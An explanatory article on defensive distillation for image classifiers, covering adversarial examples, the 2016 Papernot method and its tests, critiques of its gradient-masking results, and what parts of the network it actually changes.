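# Defensive distillation against adversarial examples, and what it changes in the network

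## Classifiers, adversarial examples and ordinary distillation

Defensive distillation trains a neural network classifier so that small, deliberate changes to its input are less likely to produce a wrong answer. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) proposed the method. At first it looked like one of the few defences that worked, but stronger attacks defeated it within about a year. The method is often described as requiring modifications to the network's layers. The accuracy of that description depends on whether "modifying a layer" means changing its design or changing the numbers inside it.

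In papers from 2026, the similar phrase "distillation defence" usually refers instead to stopping outsiders from copying a commercial language model by training their own model on its outputs. For example, Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, alter the style of a model's answers to suspicious queries.

### Layers, logits and weights

An image classifier takes in pixel values and outputs a probability for each class on a fixed list. The usual test case is MNIST, a collection of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits in ten classes. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, so it can be written as a list of 784 numbers between 0 and 1. Researchers also often use CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes such as frog, ship and truck.

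The network does its work in layers. A typical layer takes the numbers from the layer before, forms weighted sums of them, adds a constant to each sum (a bias) and passes the results through a simple non-linear function. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write the whole classifier as a chain, to be read from right to left:

$$F = \text{softmax} \circ F_n \circ F_{n-1} \circ \cdots \circ F_1$$

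The numbers that come out of $F_n$ are the logits, one raw score per class, which may be of any size and either sign. The softmax, the last layer, turns them into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$F_i(x) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_l e^{z_l/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit for class $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which is 1 in ordinary networks. A higher temperature pulls the probabilities closer together but doesn't change their order, so the class with the highest probability stays the same.

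The architecture of a network is the number, kind, size and order of its layers. The MNIST network that Papernot and colleagues used has nine layers: two convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, a pooling layer that shrinks the result, two more convolutional layers, another pooling layer, two fully connected layers of 200 units each, and a softmax layer with ten outputs. The weights, which here include the biases, are the numbers in these layers that the network learns during training. The first layer has 32 filters of three by three pixels, each with one bias, which makes 320 weights for a grey image. The architecture fixes the number of weights but not their values, so retraining the network from scratch replaces all the values and keeps the same nine layers.

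The meaning of "architecture" varies, even within one research group. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) defines it to include the weight and bias values, whereas the same group's defensive distillation paper separates the architecture from its parameter values. The narrower meaning, which excludes those values, is more common, and the claim about modified layers makes little sense without it.

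During training, the network processes a labelled image, and a loss function measures how far its output is from the label. Backpropagation then computes the gradient, which is how the loss would change for a tiny change in each weight, and the training program adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation can just as easily compute how the loss would change for a tiny change in each pixel, and many attacks rely on this.

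### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately changed so that a classifier gives a wrong answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They made hard-to-see changes to correctly classified photographs that caused a well-known image network to label all of them "ostrich". They were able to create adversarial examples from every image they tried, on every network they studied.

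The changes have to be deliberate, because random noise does much less damage. On MNIST, a classifier was still right about half the time when random noise made the digits hardly readable, but adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero. Szegedy and colleagues also found that adversarial examples transfer, meaning that examples made on one network often fool another. Examples made on a network with hidden layers of 200 units produced a 20.3% error rate on a separately trained network with layers of 100 units, where somewhat larger random noise produced no errors. Transfer between some other pairs of networks was much weaker, with error rates as low as 2%.

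It was at first unclear why such small changes matter so much. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed a simple arithmetic explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Suppose a unit adds up $n$ inputs with weights of average size $m$. An attacker who moves every input by $\epsilon$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the sum by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs. With 784 pixels and an average weight size of 0.1, changing each pixel by 0.05, a twentieth of its range, raises the sum by about 3.9.

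A targeted attack tries to make the classifier output one chosen wrong class, such as 7 for an image of a 1. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class, so it is easier.

"Slightly" needs a measure, and researchers commonly use three. The $L_0$ distance counts the pixels that have changed. The $L_2$ distance is the ordinary Euclidean one: square each pixel's change, add up the squares and take the root. The $L_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single pixel. They can rank the same two changes in opposite ways, as a pair of alterations to a 784-pixel digit shows:

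| Alteration | $L_0$ | $L_2$ | $L_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four pixels go from black to white | 4 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Every pixel moves by 0.05 | 784 | 1.4 | 0.05 |

The four white specks are a tiny change when measured by the number of pixels changed, but as large as possible when measured by the largest change to any pixel. The reverse is true of the faint overall shift. Carlini and Wagner point out that none of these measures matches human perception perfectly, and they don't say which is best. In practice, a claim that a network is robust applies to one measure and one size of change, and may not hold for others.

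### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows everything about the network, including its weights, and can compute any gradient. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the answers, which Papernot and colleagues compare to using the network as an oracle. Because adversarial examples can transfer between networks, a black-box attacker can label a set of images by querying the target, train a substitute network on them, attack the substitute with full knowledge and send the resulting images to the target. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) describes an attack of this kind. Carlini and Wagner cite such substitutes as a reason to assume a white-box attacker.

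An adaptive attacker designs the attack around the defence it faces. A white-box attacker has access to every weight in the network, but is not adaptive if they run a standard attack without modification. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026), which concerns the copying of language models, lists several areas of machine learning, including defence against adversarial examples, where defences held up against fixed attacks and then fell to adaptive ones.

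### The two attacks of the first tests

The fast gradient sign method, from Goodfellow and colleagues, uses one backward pass through the network to find out whether raising each pixel would raise or lower the loss $J$. It then moves all the pixels at once by the same small amount $\epsilon$, each in the direction that raises the loss for the correct label $y$:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

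The targeted version replaces $y$ with the chosen wrong class and has a minus sign, since the attacker now wants to lower the loss for that class. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives both forms.

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which Papernot and colleagues introduced, changes a few pixels by a lot. It first computes the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of each class probability with respect to each pixel. It then picks the pair of pixels that best raises the target class while lowering the rest, turns both up to full intensity, and repeats the process until the network predicts the target class or the attack reaches its limit on changed pixels. On MNIST, it reached the target class 97.10% of the time and changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, about 32 out of 784.

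The fast gradient sign method suits the $L_\infty$ measure and JSMA suits $L_0$. The original evaluation of defensive distillation used only JSMA, and *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) later added the fast gradient sign method. Both attacks rely on the input gradient, which is how much the network's output changes for a tiny change in each input value. If those gradients shrink to almost zero, both attacks fail, whether or not adversarial examples still exist. When they do still exist, this is called gradient masking.

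### Adversarial training

The most direct defence is to generate adversarial examples during training and teach the network their correct classes. Szegedy and colleagues tried an early version, but each example required a slow search. The fast gradient sign method made the examples quick to compute. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to give clean and adversarial images equal weight in the loss, and the error rate of one type of MNIST network on adversarial images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The trained network was still confident when it misclassified an adversarial image, at 81.4% on average.

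Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the idea in its standard form:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

The inner part is the attack, which finds the change $\delta$, within an allowed set $\mathcal{S}$, that makes the loss $L$ as large as possible. The outer part is the training, which finds weights $\theta$ that keep this worst-case loss small. If it is small, no allowed change can fool the network. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with many small gradient steps instead of the single large step of the fast gradient sign method. Their networks kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they ran.

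Robustness has improved since then, but slowly. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists a 2023 model with 70.69% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when an attacker may change each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks that model fifth on RobustBench, the public leaderboard for such networks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes a modest loss of accuracy on clean images as a common trade-off of adversarial training.

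Adversarial training changes a network's weights and can leave its architecture unchanged, although Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean images.

### Distillation before it was a defence

Distillation began as a way to make networks smaller. A developer can use a huge model, or an average over many models, during training, but a service with many users needs a model that runs quickly and with little computation. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, therefore trained the large model first, as a teacher, and then trained a small student to reproduce the teacher's outputs.

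A hard label for a picture of a 2 is a 1 for the class "2" and a 0 for the other nine classes. The student trains on soft labels, which are the teacher's full lists of probabilities and include how likely each wrong answer is. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a picture of a BMW is unlikely to be mistaken for a garbage truck, but far less likely to be mistaken for a carrot. A hard label omits this difference because it assigns 0 to both wrong classes.

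A good teacher assigns almost all of the probability to one class. It might give one particular 2 a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7. These values show that the digit looks more like a 3 than a 7, but they are so close to zero that they have almost no influence on training. Raising the temperature increases these small probabilities. At $T = 20$, counting only these three classes, the same logits give about 54% for the 2, 27% for the 3 and 19% for the 7.

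The teacher produces soft labels at a high temperature, and the student trains on them at the same temperature. After training, the student goes back to $T = 1$. When the correct labels were available, Hinton and colleagues got better results by adding a second loss term for them, with a lower weight.

The gradient shows what the extra information does. For each training image, the gradient of the loss with respect to the student's logit $z_i$ is

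$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial z_i} = \frac{1}{T}(q_i - p_i)$$

where $q_i$ is the student's probability for class $i$ and $p_i$ is the label. With a hard label $p_i$ is zero for every wrong class, so training pushes all of them towards zero no matter how much the image resembles them. With a soft label each class has its own target. When the temperature is high compared with the logits, and the logits average to zero, the expression becomes approximately $(z_i - v_i)/(NT^2)$, where $v_i$ is the teacher's logit and $N$ the number of classes. At that point the student is simply copying the teacher's logits.

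The method worked well on MNIST. A large network with two hidden layers of 1,200 units made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one with layers of 800 units made 146. The same small network made 74 when trained to match the large one's soft labels at a temperature of 20. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit, because the small network that made 146 errors had no protection against overfitting. A second experiment gives stronger evidence. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training images, so it could learn about 3s only from the small probability of "3" in the soft labels of other digits. The student still classified 877 of the 1,010 test 3s correctly. After the researchers raised the bias for the class "3" by an amount chosen using the test set, it got 98.6% of them right.

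The main change Papernot and colleagues made to this procedure was to give the teacher and the student the same architecture, because they wanted a network that was harder to fool rather than a smaller one.

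## The 2016 method and its first tests

Papernot and colleagues presented defensive distillation at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2016. They wanted a defence that would have little effect on the architecture, keep the network accurate and fast in use, and work against adversarial examples fairly close to the training images. They therefore rejected some older ideas. They expected weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, to make the network fit the data too loosely, and they thought direct penalties on the input gradient would make training too computationally demanding. With distillation, developers have to train two networks but use only one, which runs as fast as an undefended network.

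### The procedure

The method has four steps:

1. Train the teacher on the training images and their hard labels, with the softmax at a high temperature $T$, such as 20 or 100.
2. Run all the training images through the teacher at the same temperature and save the probabilities. These are the soft labels.
3. Train a second network, with the same architecture, on the same images and the soft labels. The temperature is still $T$.
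4. Set the temperature of this distilled network to 1 and deploy it.

Hinton and colleagues had got better results by including some of the correct labels in training, but defensive distillation trains the second network on the soft labels alone.

The two networks minimise different losses. Let $F_i(X)$ be the probability that the teacher gives to class $i$ for an image $X$, with the softmax at temperature $T$. The teacher's loss is the usual cross-entropy, averaged over the training set $\mathcal{X}$:

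$$\min_{\theta_F} \; -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|} \sum_{X \in \mathcal{X}} \sum_{i} Y_i(X) \log F_i(X)$$

$Y_i(X)$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for all the others, so only one term of the inner sum survives. The loss for an image is therefore just minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. For the distilled network $F^d$, the teacher's probabilities take the place of $Y$:

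$$\min_{\theta_{F^d}} \; -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|} \sum_{X \in \mathcal{X}} \sum_{i} F_i(X) \log F^d_i(X)$$

With soft labels, every class contributes to the loss. Papernot and colleagues give the example of a badly written 7 that looks like a 1, for which the teacher's probabilities are 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1". If the network were trained on the hard label, the loss would keep falling as the network approached complete certainty that the digit is a 7. With the soft label, the loss is lowest, at about 0.67, when the network also gives 0.6 and 0.4, and it rises to about 1.85 if the network gives 0.99 and 0.01.

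### Why soft labels might help

In their conference talk, Papernot and colleagues offered two intuitions for why the method should work: soft labels constrain training, and a high temperature shrinks the Jacobian.

Hard labels push the probability of every wrong class towards zero, and Papernot and colleagues argue that this makes the network overconfident. Soft labels constrain each output in proportion to how likely that class is, so the network should fit individual training images less tightly and behave more consistently on images near them.

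There is an awkward point here, which they acknowledge. The distilled network's loss on an image splits into two parts:

$$H(F(X)) + \mathrm{KL}\left(F(X) \,\|\, F^d(X)\right)$$

The first part is the entropy of the teacher's probabilities, which the distilled network can't affect. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distilled network's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero only when the two agree. Perfect training would therefore produce a copy of the teacher, with the same weaknesses. Their answer is that real training is imperfect and uses a limited number of images, and that in practice the distilled network behaves better under attack. This relies on the experiments and doesn't explain why the imperfections should make the network safer.

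Papernot and colleagues also tried to connect the method to learning theory. A learning rule is stable if replacing one training example changes the loss on any example only slightly, by an amount that shrinks as the training set grows. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a stable rule that gets close to the lowest possible training loss will generalise, meaning that its loss on new data approaches the best achievable. Papernot and colleagues argue that, at a suitable temperature, two teachers whose training sets differ by one image produce almost the same soft labels, and that this makes distillation stable. They concede that they have not strictly proved that a distilled network generalises better than an ordinary one.

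Even a full proof would have applied only to new images from the same source as the training images. An attacker's images don't come from that source, and the same paper notes that adversarial examples are not a traditional overfitting problem. Carlini and Wagner suggest that less overfitting might remove adversarial examples if they sat in "blind spots" of a highly non-linear network. They see less reason to expect distillation to help if the examples arise because networks are locally close to linear, as Goodfellow and colleagues proposed.

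### Why a high temperature might help

The second intuition concerns the Jacobian, which the attacker uses to decide which pixels to change. At temperature $T$, the derivative of the probability of class $i$ with respect to input value $X_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial X_j} = \frac{1}{T} \, F_i \sum_{l} F_l \, \frac{\partial (z_i - z_l)}{\partial X_j}$$

Papernot and colleagues conclude that, for fixed logits, raising $T$ makes every entry of the Jacobian smaller. They base this on the factor $1/T$ at the front and the division of the logits by $T$ inside the softmax.

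This isn't true in general. With only two classes, the formula reduces to $F_1 F_2 / T$ times the difference between the two logit derivatives. Suppose the logits are 1 and 0, so the network's confidence is low. Raising the temperature from 1 to 100 lowers $F_1 F_2 / T$ from about 0.2 to 0.0025, as claimed. If the logits are 10 and 0, the network is highly confident at $T = 1$. One of the two probabilities is close to zero, so $F_1 F_2 / T$ is only about 0.00005. At $T = 100$ it is 0.0025, about 50 times larger. A higher temperature can therefore make the Jacobian larger for a confident classifier, and the MNIST networks in the paper had confidence values near 99%.

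A bigger problem is that the attacker faces the deployed network, which runs at $T = 1$, so the factor $1/T$ disappears. Returning to $T = 1$ doesn't change the weights or the logits, so any entry that was small only because $T$ was large should grow again.

Papernot and colleagues saw this difficulty. Their intuition was that the lower sensitivity is "encoded in the weights during training" and therefore persists at $T = 1$. They wrote that this explanation matched their experiments but needed further formal analysis, which they planned to do. The defence depends on this step, because without it there is no theoretical reason for the deployed network to have small gradients. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, later found a simpler reason, that training at a high temperature makes the logits much larger.

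### The main experiment

Papernot and colleagues tested the method on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 network has the same nine-layer sequence as the MNIST network, but twice as many filters in each convolutional layer and 256 units instead of 200 in each fully connected layer. Both networks trained for 50 passes through the data. Without distillation, the MNIST network classified 99.51% of its test images correctly, and the CIFAR-10 network 80.95%.

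The attack was JSMA, which changes a few input values by a large amount. For each dataset, the researchers picked 100 test images at random and tried to make the network misclassify each one as each of the nine wrong classes, for a total of 900 targeted attempts per network. An attempt failed if changing 112 input values did not produce the target class. That limit is 14.3% of the 784 values in an MNIST image, but only 3.6% of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image (32 by 32 pixels in three colours).

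The limit of 112 pixels came from an experiment with human viewers. In the paper that introduced JSMA, Papernot and colleagues showed 1,707 altered digits to 184 people online. They classified about 90% of the digits correctly when the attack had changed no more than 14.29% of the pixels (112 pixels), and 71% when it had changed more. Since an adversarial example should still look like the original digit to a person, an attack that has to change more than 112 pixels has arguably failed.

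The researchers then repeated the attack on networks distilled at nine different temperatures. These are the percentages of attempts that succeeded:

| Distillation temperature | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 87.89 | 95.89 |
| 1 | 92.78 | 91 |
| 2 | 87.67 | 82.23 |
| 5 | 67 | 24.67 |
| 10 | 47.56 | 6.78 |
| 20 | 18.23 | 1.34 |
| 30 | 13.23 | 1.44 |
| 40 | 9.34 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 6.23 | 1.45 |
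| 100 | 5.11 | 0.45 |

At $T = 100$, about four of the 900 attempts succeeded on MNIST and 46 on CIFAR-10. From $T = 20$ upwards, the MNIST results differ by at most nine attempts, too few to say one temperature is better than another. The CIFAR-10 results keep improving up to $T = 100$, but more and more slowly. (The paper's text gives slightly different CIFAR-10 figures for $T = 20$, a fall from 89.9% to 16.76%.)

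Papernot and colleagues suggest that the improvement levels off once the probabilities are nearly equal, because raising the temperature further can't make them much smoother. The highest probability from the CIFAR-10 network averaged 0.72 at $T = 1$, 0.14 at $T = 20$ and 0.11 at $T = 40$. With ten classes, the highest probability can't fall below 0.10.

Networks that went through the whole procedure at the ordinary temperature, $T = 1$, including training on soft labels, had almost no protection. On CIFAR-10 the attack even did slightly better than against the undistilled network. On MNIST this may be because a teacher at $T = 1$ is so certain that its soft labels are practically hard labels. That explanation is weaker for CIFAR-10, where an average top probability of 0.72 leaves more than a quarter of the probability for the other classes. If the teacher was similarly unsure about its training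 images, the distilled network received a good deal of information about how the classes resemble each other but was no harder to fool.

The defence changed accuracy little. At $T = 20$, the distilled MNIST network classified 99.05% of the test images correctly, about half a percentage point less than the original, and the CIFAR-10 network improved slightly to 81.39%. The largest drop in accuracy at any temperature was under 1.28 points on MNIST and 1.37 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the MNIST network and found a similarly small drop, from 99.4% before distillation to 99.1% after it at $T = 100$.

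### Vanishing gradients and rising confidence

To find out why the attack failed, Papernot and colleagues measured the average size of the input gradient for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images:

| Average gradient size | Images, no distillation | Images, $T = 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| Larger than 0.001 | 4,763 | 172 |
| Smaller than $10^{-40}$ | 8 | 7,908 |

Papernot and colleagues report that defensive distillation reduced the network's gradients by factors larger than $10^{30}$, and they take this as evidence that the distilled network is smoother around the images. They argue that when gradients are smaller, an attacker must change an image more to get a wrong answer.

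Gradients this small suggest that the attack may have failed without the network having become robust. The experiments used 32-bit arithmetic, in which the smallest number stored at full precision is about $10^{-38}$. A gradient below $10^{-40}$ is practically zero, so an attack that ranks pixels by their gradients cannot rank them. Yet a classifier's output can be almost perfectly flat at one image and still change abruptly a short distance away. In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), Papernot and McDaniel, two of the method's inventors, attributed its later failure to gradient masking.

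The way they ran the attack may have made this worse. The original version of JSMA computes its derivatives from the logits because, as Papernot and colleagues explained in the earlier paper, the softmax produces extreme derivative values and the attack works better without it. But Carlini and Wagner report, from personal communication with the inventors, that the tests on distilled networks used the softmax outputs. This choice probably didn't decide the result, since Carlini and Wagner found that the logit version also fails on a distilled network, for a different reason. Still, the failure of two versions of one attack is weak evidence that the network is robust.

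Papernot and colleagues also measured the confidence of the deployed CIFAR-10 networks. They averaged the probability of the predicted class over the test set, counting every wrong answer as zero. This average rose from 71.85% for distillation at $T = 1$ to 81.06% at $T = 20$. Dividing the second figure by the accuracy at $T = 20$, which was 81.39%, gives an average confidence of 99.6% in the *correct* answers. They regarded the increase as an advantage, but it is hard to reconcile with their first argument, that soft labels keep a network from becoming overconfident.

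### What the robustness figures can show

The paper also reports a more direct measure of robustness, which is the average size of the smallest change that produces a wrong answer:

$$\rho_{adv}(F) = \mathbb{E}_{X} \left[ \min_{\delta X} \left\{ \|\delta X\| : \text{class}(X + \delta X) \neq \text{class}(X) \right\} \right]$$

A higher value means a more robust network. Trying every possible change to an image is impractical, so Papernot and colleagues estimated the value with JSMA. They ran the attack on each of the 10,000 test images, once for each of the nine target classes, counted how many input values it altered, and took the smallest count for each image.

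On MNIST the figure rose from 1.55% of the input values without distillation to 13.79% at $T = 20$, an increase of 790%. The highest value reported is 14.08%. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 0.39% to about 2.6% at $T = 50$, an increase of 556%. They add that changes as large as 13.79% might alter which digit a person sees or trigger an automatic check for unusual inputs.

But 14.08% of 784 pixels is about 110, and the attack stops at 112. Only a successful attack puts an upper limit on the size of the smallest harmful change, and nearly all attempts on the distilled network failed. The paper doesn't explain how the failed attempts entered the average. In the earlier JSMA paper, Papernot and colleagues counted failures at the maximum number of pixels when they averaged over all attempts.

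If they did the same here, the stopping rule could account for almost the entire figure. At the lowest MNIST success rate, 0.45%, about four attempts succeeded, so at most four of the 100 images had even one successful attack. If the other 96 images count as 112 pixels each and the four successes needed 70 pixels on average, the mean is about 110 pixels, or 14.07%. If the researchers had let the attack change 200 pixels and it had still failed on those 96 images, the same calculation would have given a "robustness" of about 25% for the same network.

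The figure for the undistilled network doesn't have this problem, because the attack nearly always succeeded there, changing about 12 pixels in the easiest direction. So 1.55% is a real upper limit on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The 790% increase therefore compares a distance with a figure that may mostly reflect the limit at which the attack stopped. The CIFAR-10 figure is less affected, since 2.6% of 3,072 values is about 79, well below the limit of 112, although failed attempts could have raised that average too.

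The MNIST result supports a narrower claim, that JSMA rarely fools the distilled network while the digit is still easy to read. The test doesn't establish the smallest change that *any* attack would need, which could be 10 pixels or 300.

### Soft labels or temperature?

A simpler kind of soft label doesn't need a teacher. The developer replaces the 1 in each hard label with 0.9 and gives every wrong class the same small value, about 0.01 when there are ten classes. When Papernot and colleagues trained the MNIST network on these labels, the attack still succeeded 86% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the distilled network.

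They concluded that information about how classes resemble each other, which smoothed labels lack, protects the network. But the two networks may have differed in more than their labels. The description of the smoothed-label test doesn't mention a raised temperature. If the temperature was 1, the closer comparison is with the network distilled at $T = 1$, where the attack succeeded 91% of the time even though the labels came from a teacher. Testing a network trained at a high temperature with ordinary hard labels would settle the question. The teacher is trained this way, but the paper reports one undistilled baseline for each dataset and no separate result for the teacher at each temperature.

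A much later study comes close to this missing test. Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*, trained networks on hard labels at temperatures from 0.1 to 100 and then tested them at $T = 1$, with no teacher and no soft labels. They used two attacks that could change each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range. One was projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack of many small steps that Mądry and colleagues used for adversarial training. The other was based on the work of Carlini and Wagner. For a standard 50-layer network on CIFAR-10, these are the percentages of test images that it classified correctly:

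| Training temperature | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini–Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.26 | 0 | 19.19 |
| 10 | 95.41 | 0.56 | 39.79 |
| 30 | 95.26 | 91.09 | 43.35 |
| 100 | 95.05 | 94.29 | 37.32 |

The PGD results greatly overstate the protection gained by raising the temperature. At $T = 100$, the network withstood PGD on 94.29% of the images, compared with 70.69% for the 2023 model trained to resist attacks of this size. But the same network withstood the other attack, in the last column, on only 37.32%, with the same limit on the changes. For at least 57% of the images, then, an adversarial example existed within the limit and PGD missed it.

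Xuan and colleagues trace the effect to the gradient that PGD follows. An untargeted attack moves the image towards all the wrong classes at once, weighted by their probabilities. In a network trained at a high temperature, an image tends to be about equally far from every wrong class, so the attack has no clear direction, and the gradient is also weak. They add that the benefit disappears when the attacker targets a single class.

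This last point limits how far their study explains the 2016 results, because JSMA does target a single class and still failed. The two studies also used different networks and attacks. The later study does show that a high training temperature can make a standard attack fail without any soft labels. This finding and the weak results at $T = 1$ make temperature a more likely cause of the 2016 results than the information in the teacher's probabilities.

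### The fast gradient sign test

The first experiments did not show whether distillation would also stop an attack that changes every pixel slightly. Papernot and colleagues acknowledged this in the original paper. They wrote that the slow search used by Szegedy and colleagues, the fast gradient sign method and genetic algorithms might still work, but they thought distillation would probably help against these attacks too.

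In a note dated 19 July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel tested defensive distillation against the fast gradient sign method. They used the same nine-layer MNIST network and made one adversarial example from each of the 10,000 test images, moving every pixel by $\epsilon = 0.3$, or 30% of its range. The attack succeeded on 88.03% of the images without distillation and on fewer than 1.5% with distillation at $T = 100$.

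This result is surprising if distillation only makes the gradients smaller, because the fast gradient sign method uses only the sign of each gradient value. Dividing all the gradients by $10^{30}$ would not change the attack. The result makes more sense if the gradients were so small that the computer rounded them to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so the pixels would not change and the "adversarial" image would be the original one. The note doesn't examine this possibility, but it fits the gradient sizes from the CIFAR-10 experiment, and Papernot and McDaniel later wrote of "numerical instabilities" in the original method.

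### The attacker who knows about the defence

None of these tests used an adaptive attack. JSMA and the fast gradient sign method both predate defensive distillation, and the researchers did not redesign either to get around it.

Papernot and colleagues considered an attacker who knows about the defence. They wrote that "it is not clear how he could exploit this to adapt its attack", and that the method would not start an arms race. They reasoned that the existing attacks are approximately optimal whatever network they target, so an attacker would gain nothing by designing a new one.

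That is a strong claim to make about JSMA, which Papernot and colleagues had described in their earlier paper as a heuristic search without backtracking. At each step it takes the pair of pixels that looks best and never reconsiders an earlier choice. Carlini and Wagner pointed out that a defence that stops such an attack may not stop others. In July 2016, the same month as the fast gradient sign note, they reported that JSMA, with a few small changes made with distillation in mind, fooled the distilled MNIST network almost every time.

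## Which parts of the network change

Defensive distillation changes the softmax and the labels during training, and it gives every weight a new value. It doesn't add, remove or resize any layer. The deployed network uses the standard softmax, so it differs from an undefended network only in its weights.

### Layers, softmax and weights

Distillation changes the values of the weights in the nine-layer MNIST network, but not their number. Seven of the layers have 312,202 weights in total, assuming the convolutions use no padding, and the two pooling layers have none. A developer could load the distilled weights into the program that runs the undefended network without changing the code.

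The softmax changes only during training. The developer chooses its temperature $T$, which training doesn't adjust. As Carlini and Wagner point out, a softmax at temperature $T$ gives the same result as an ordinary softmax whose inputs have been divided by $T$. The developer adds this division before the softmax for training and deletes it afterwards.

The labels are outside the network, and neither the hard nor the soft ones are part of the deployed program.

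The weights change throughout the network, because the distilled network is a separate network with its own training run. Training the same undefended network twice from different random starting points also gives two different sets of weights, but the distilled network's weights systematically produce much larger logits.

### Conflicting descriptions

Papernot and colleagues listed low impact on the architecture as their first requirement for a defence. They preferred limited changes because a new architecture would need its own analysis. They stated that their method, unlike some earlier proposals, requires no change to the architecture. One of those proposals replaced the usual activation functions with radial basis functions, which respond most strongly to inputs near a stored pattern. Another, by Gu and Rigazio, stacked a noise-removing network with the classifier, but attackers could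 still fool the combination.

In their July 2016 note, Papernot and McDaniel wrote that defensive distillation alters training "essentially by re-configuring its last layer". The last layer is the softmax, which is reconfigured by dividing its inputs by the temperature $T$. This is compatible with the original paper, because a layer can keep its place and size while computing a slightly different function. The change applies only during training, because they set the temperature back to 1 at deployment.

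Surveys disagree about how to classify the method. Zhang and Li (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, list it in a table under "Modifying the network", but in their text they credit it with leaving the architecture unchanged. They add that designers have to introduce a temperature and change the objective function. They also describe the second network as smaller than the first, which is true of ordinary distillation but not of defensive distillation.

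Mahfuz, Sahay and El Gamal (2021), in *Mitigating Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks via Denoising and Compression*, divide defences into those that modify the network, the training process or the input. They put distillation in the training group, although they describe the soft labels as coming from a network with "a modified softmax layer". Their network group includes both adding an extra class for adversarial examples, which enlarges the last layer, and penalising the input gradient, which affects only the training loss. So a method's group in such a survey doesn't show whether the method changes the network's layers.

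The descriptions use at least three meanings of "modifying layers":

| Meaning | Does defensive distillation do it? | Description it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Adding, removing or resizing layers | No | Papernot and colleagues, who deny any such change |
| Changing the function a layer computes | Only in the softmax, and only during training | Papernot and McDaniel's "re-configuring" |
| Changing the numbers inside layers | Yes, in every layer that has weights | Zhang and Li's table heading, read broadly |

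The statement that defensive distillation "requires modifying network layers" is false in the first sense and true in the third. The third sense says little about this method in particular, because adversarial training and even routine retraining also change the numbers inside layers. (A later version of defensive distillation adds an output class, so it does change the architecture.)

### Why the logits grow

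The loss depends on the logits only after division by $T$, so a network with logits $Tz$ has the same loss at temperature $T$ as an ordinary network with logits $z$ has at $T = 1$. Minimizing the loss at a high temperature therefore pushes the logits towards values about $T$ times as large.

Carlini and Wagner checked this on MNIST by measuring the $L_1$ norm of the logits, which is the sum of their absolute values. The mean was 5.8 for the undistilled network and 482 for a network distilled at $T = 100$, about 83 times as large. The standard deviations were 6.4 and 457, close to the means, so the size of the logits varies a lot.

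Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, found a smaller increase on the simpler task of telling two kinds of MNIST digit apart, where distillation at $T = 30$ made the logits roughly 15 times larger. Both increases are smaller than a factor of $T$. One likely reason is that the gradient of the loss with respect to each logit contains a factor of $1/T$. At a high temperature, the logits need to grow more but receive smaller gradients, so they may still be growing when training stops.

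The growth could be spread across the network. Apart from the effect of biases, doubling the input to any layer in the MNIST network doubles its output. If each of the seven layers with weights made its output 1.93 times larger, and the biases grew to match, the logits would be 100 times larger without any single layer looking unusual. Carlini and Wagner measured only the logits, so their figures don't show which layers are responsible.

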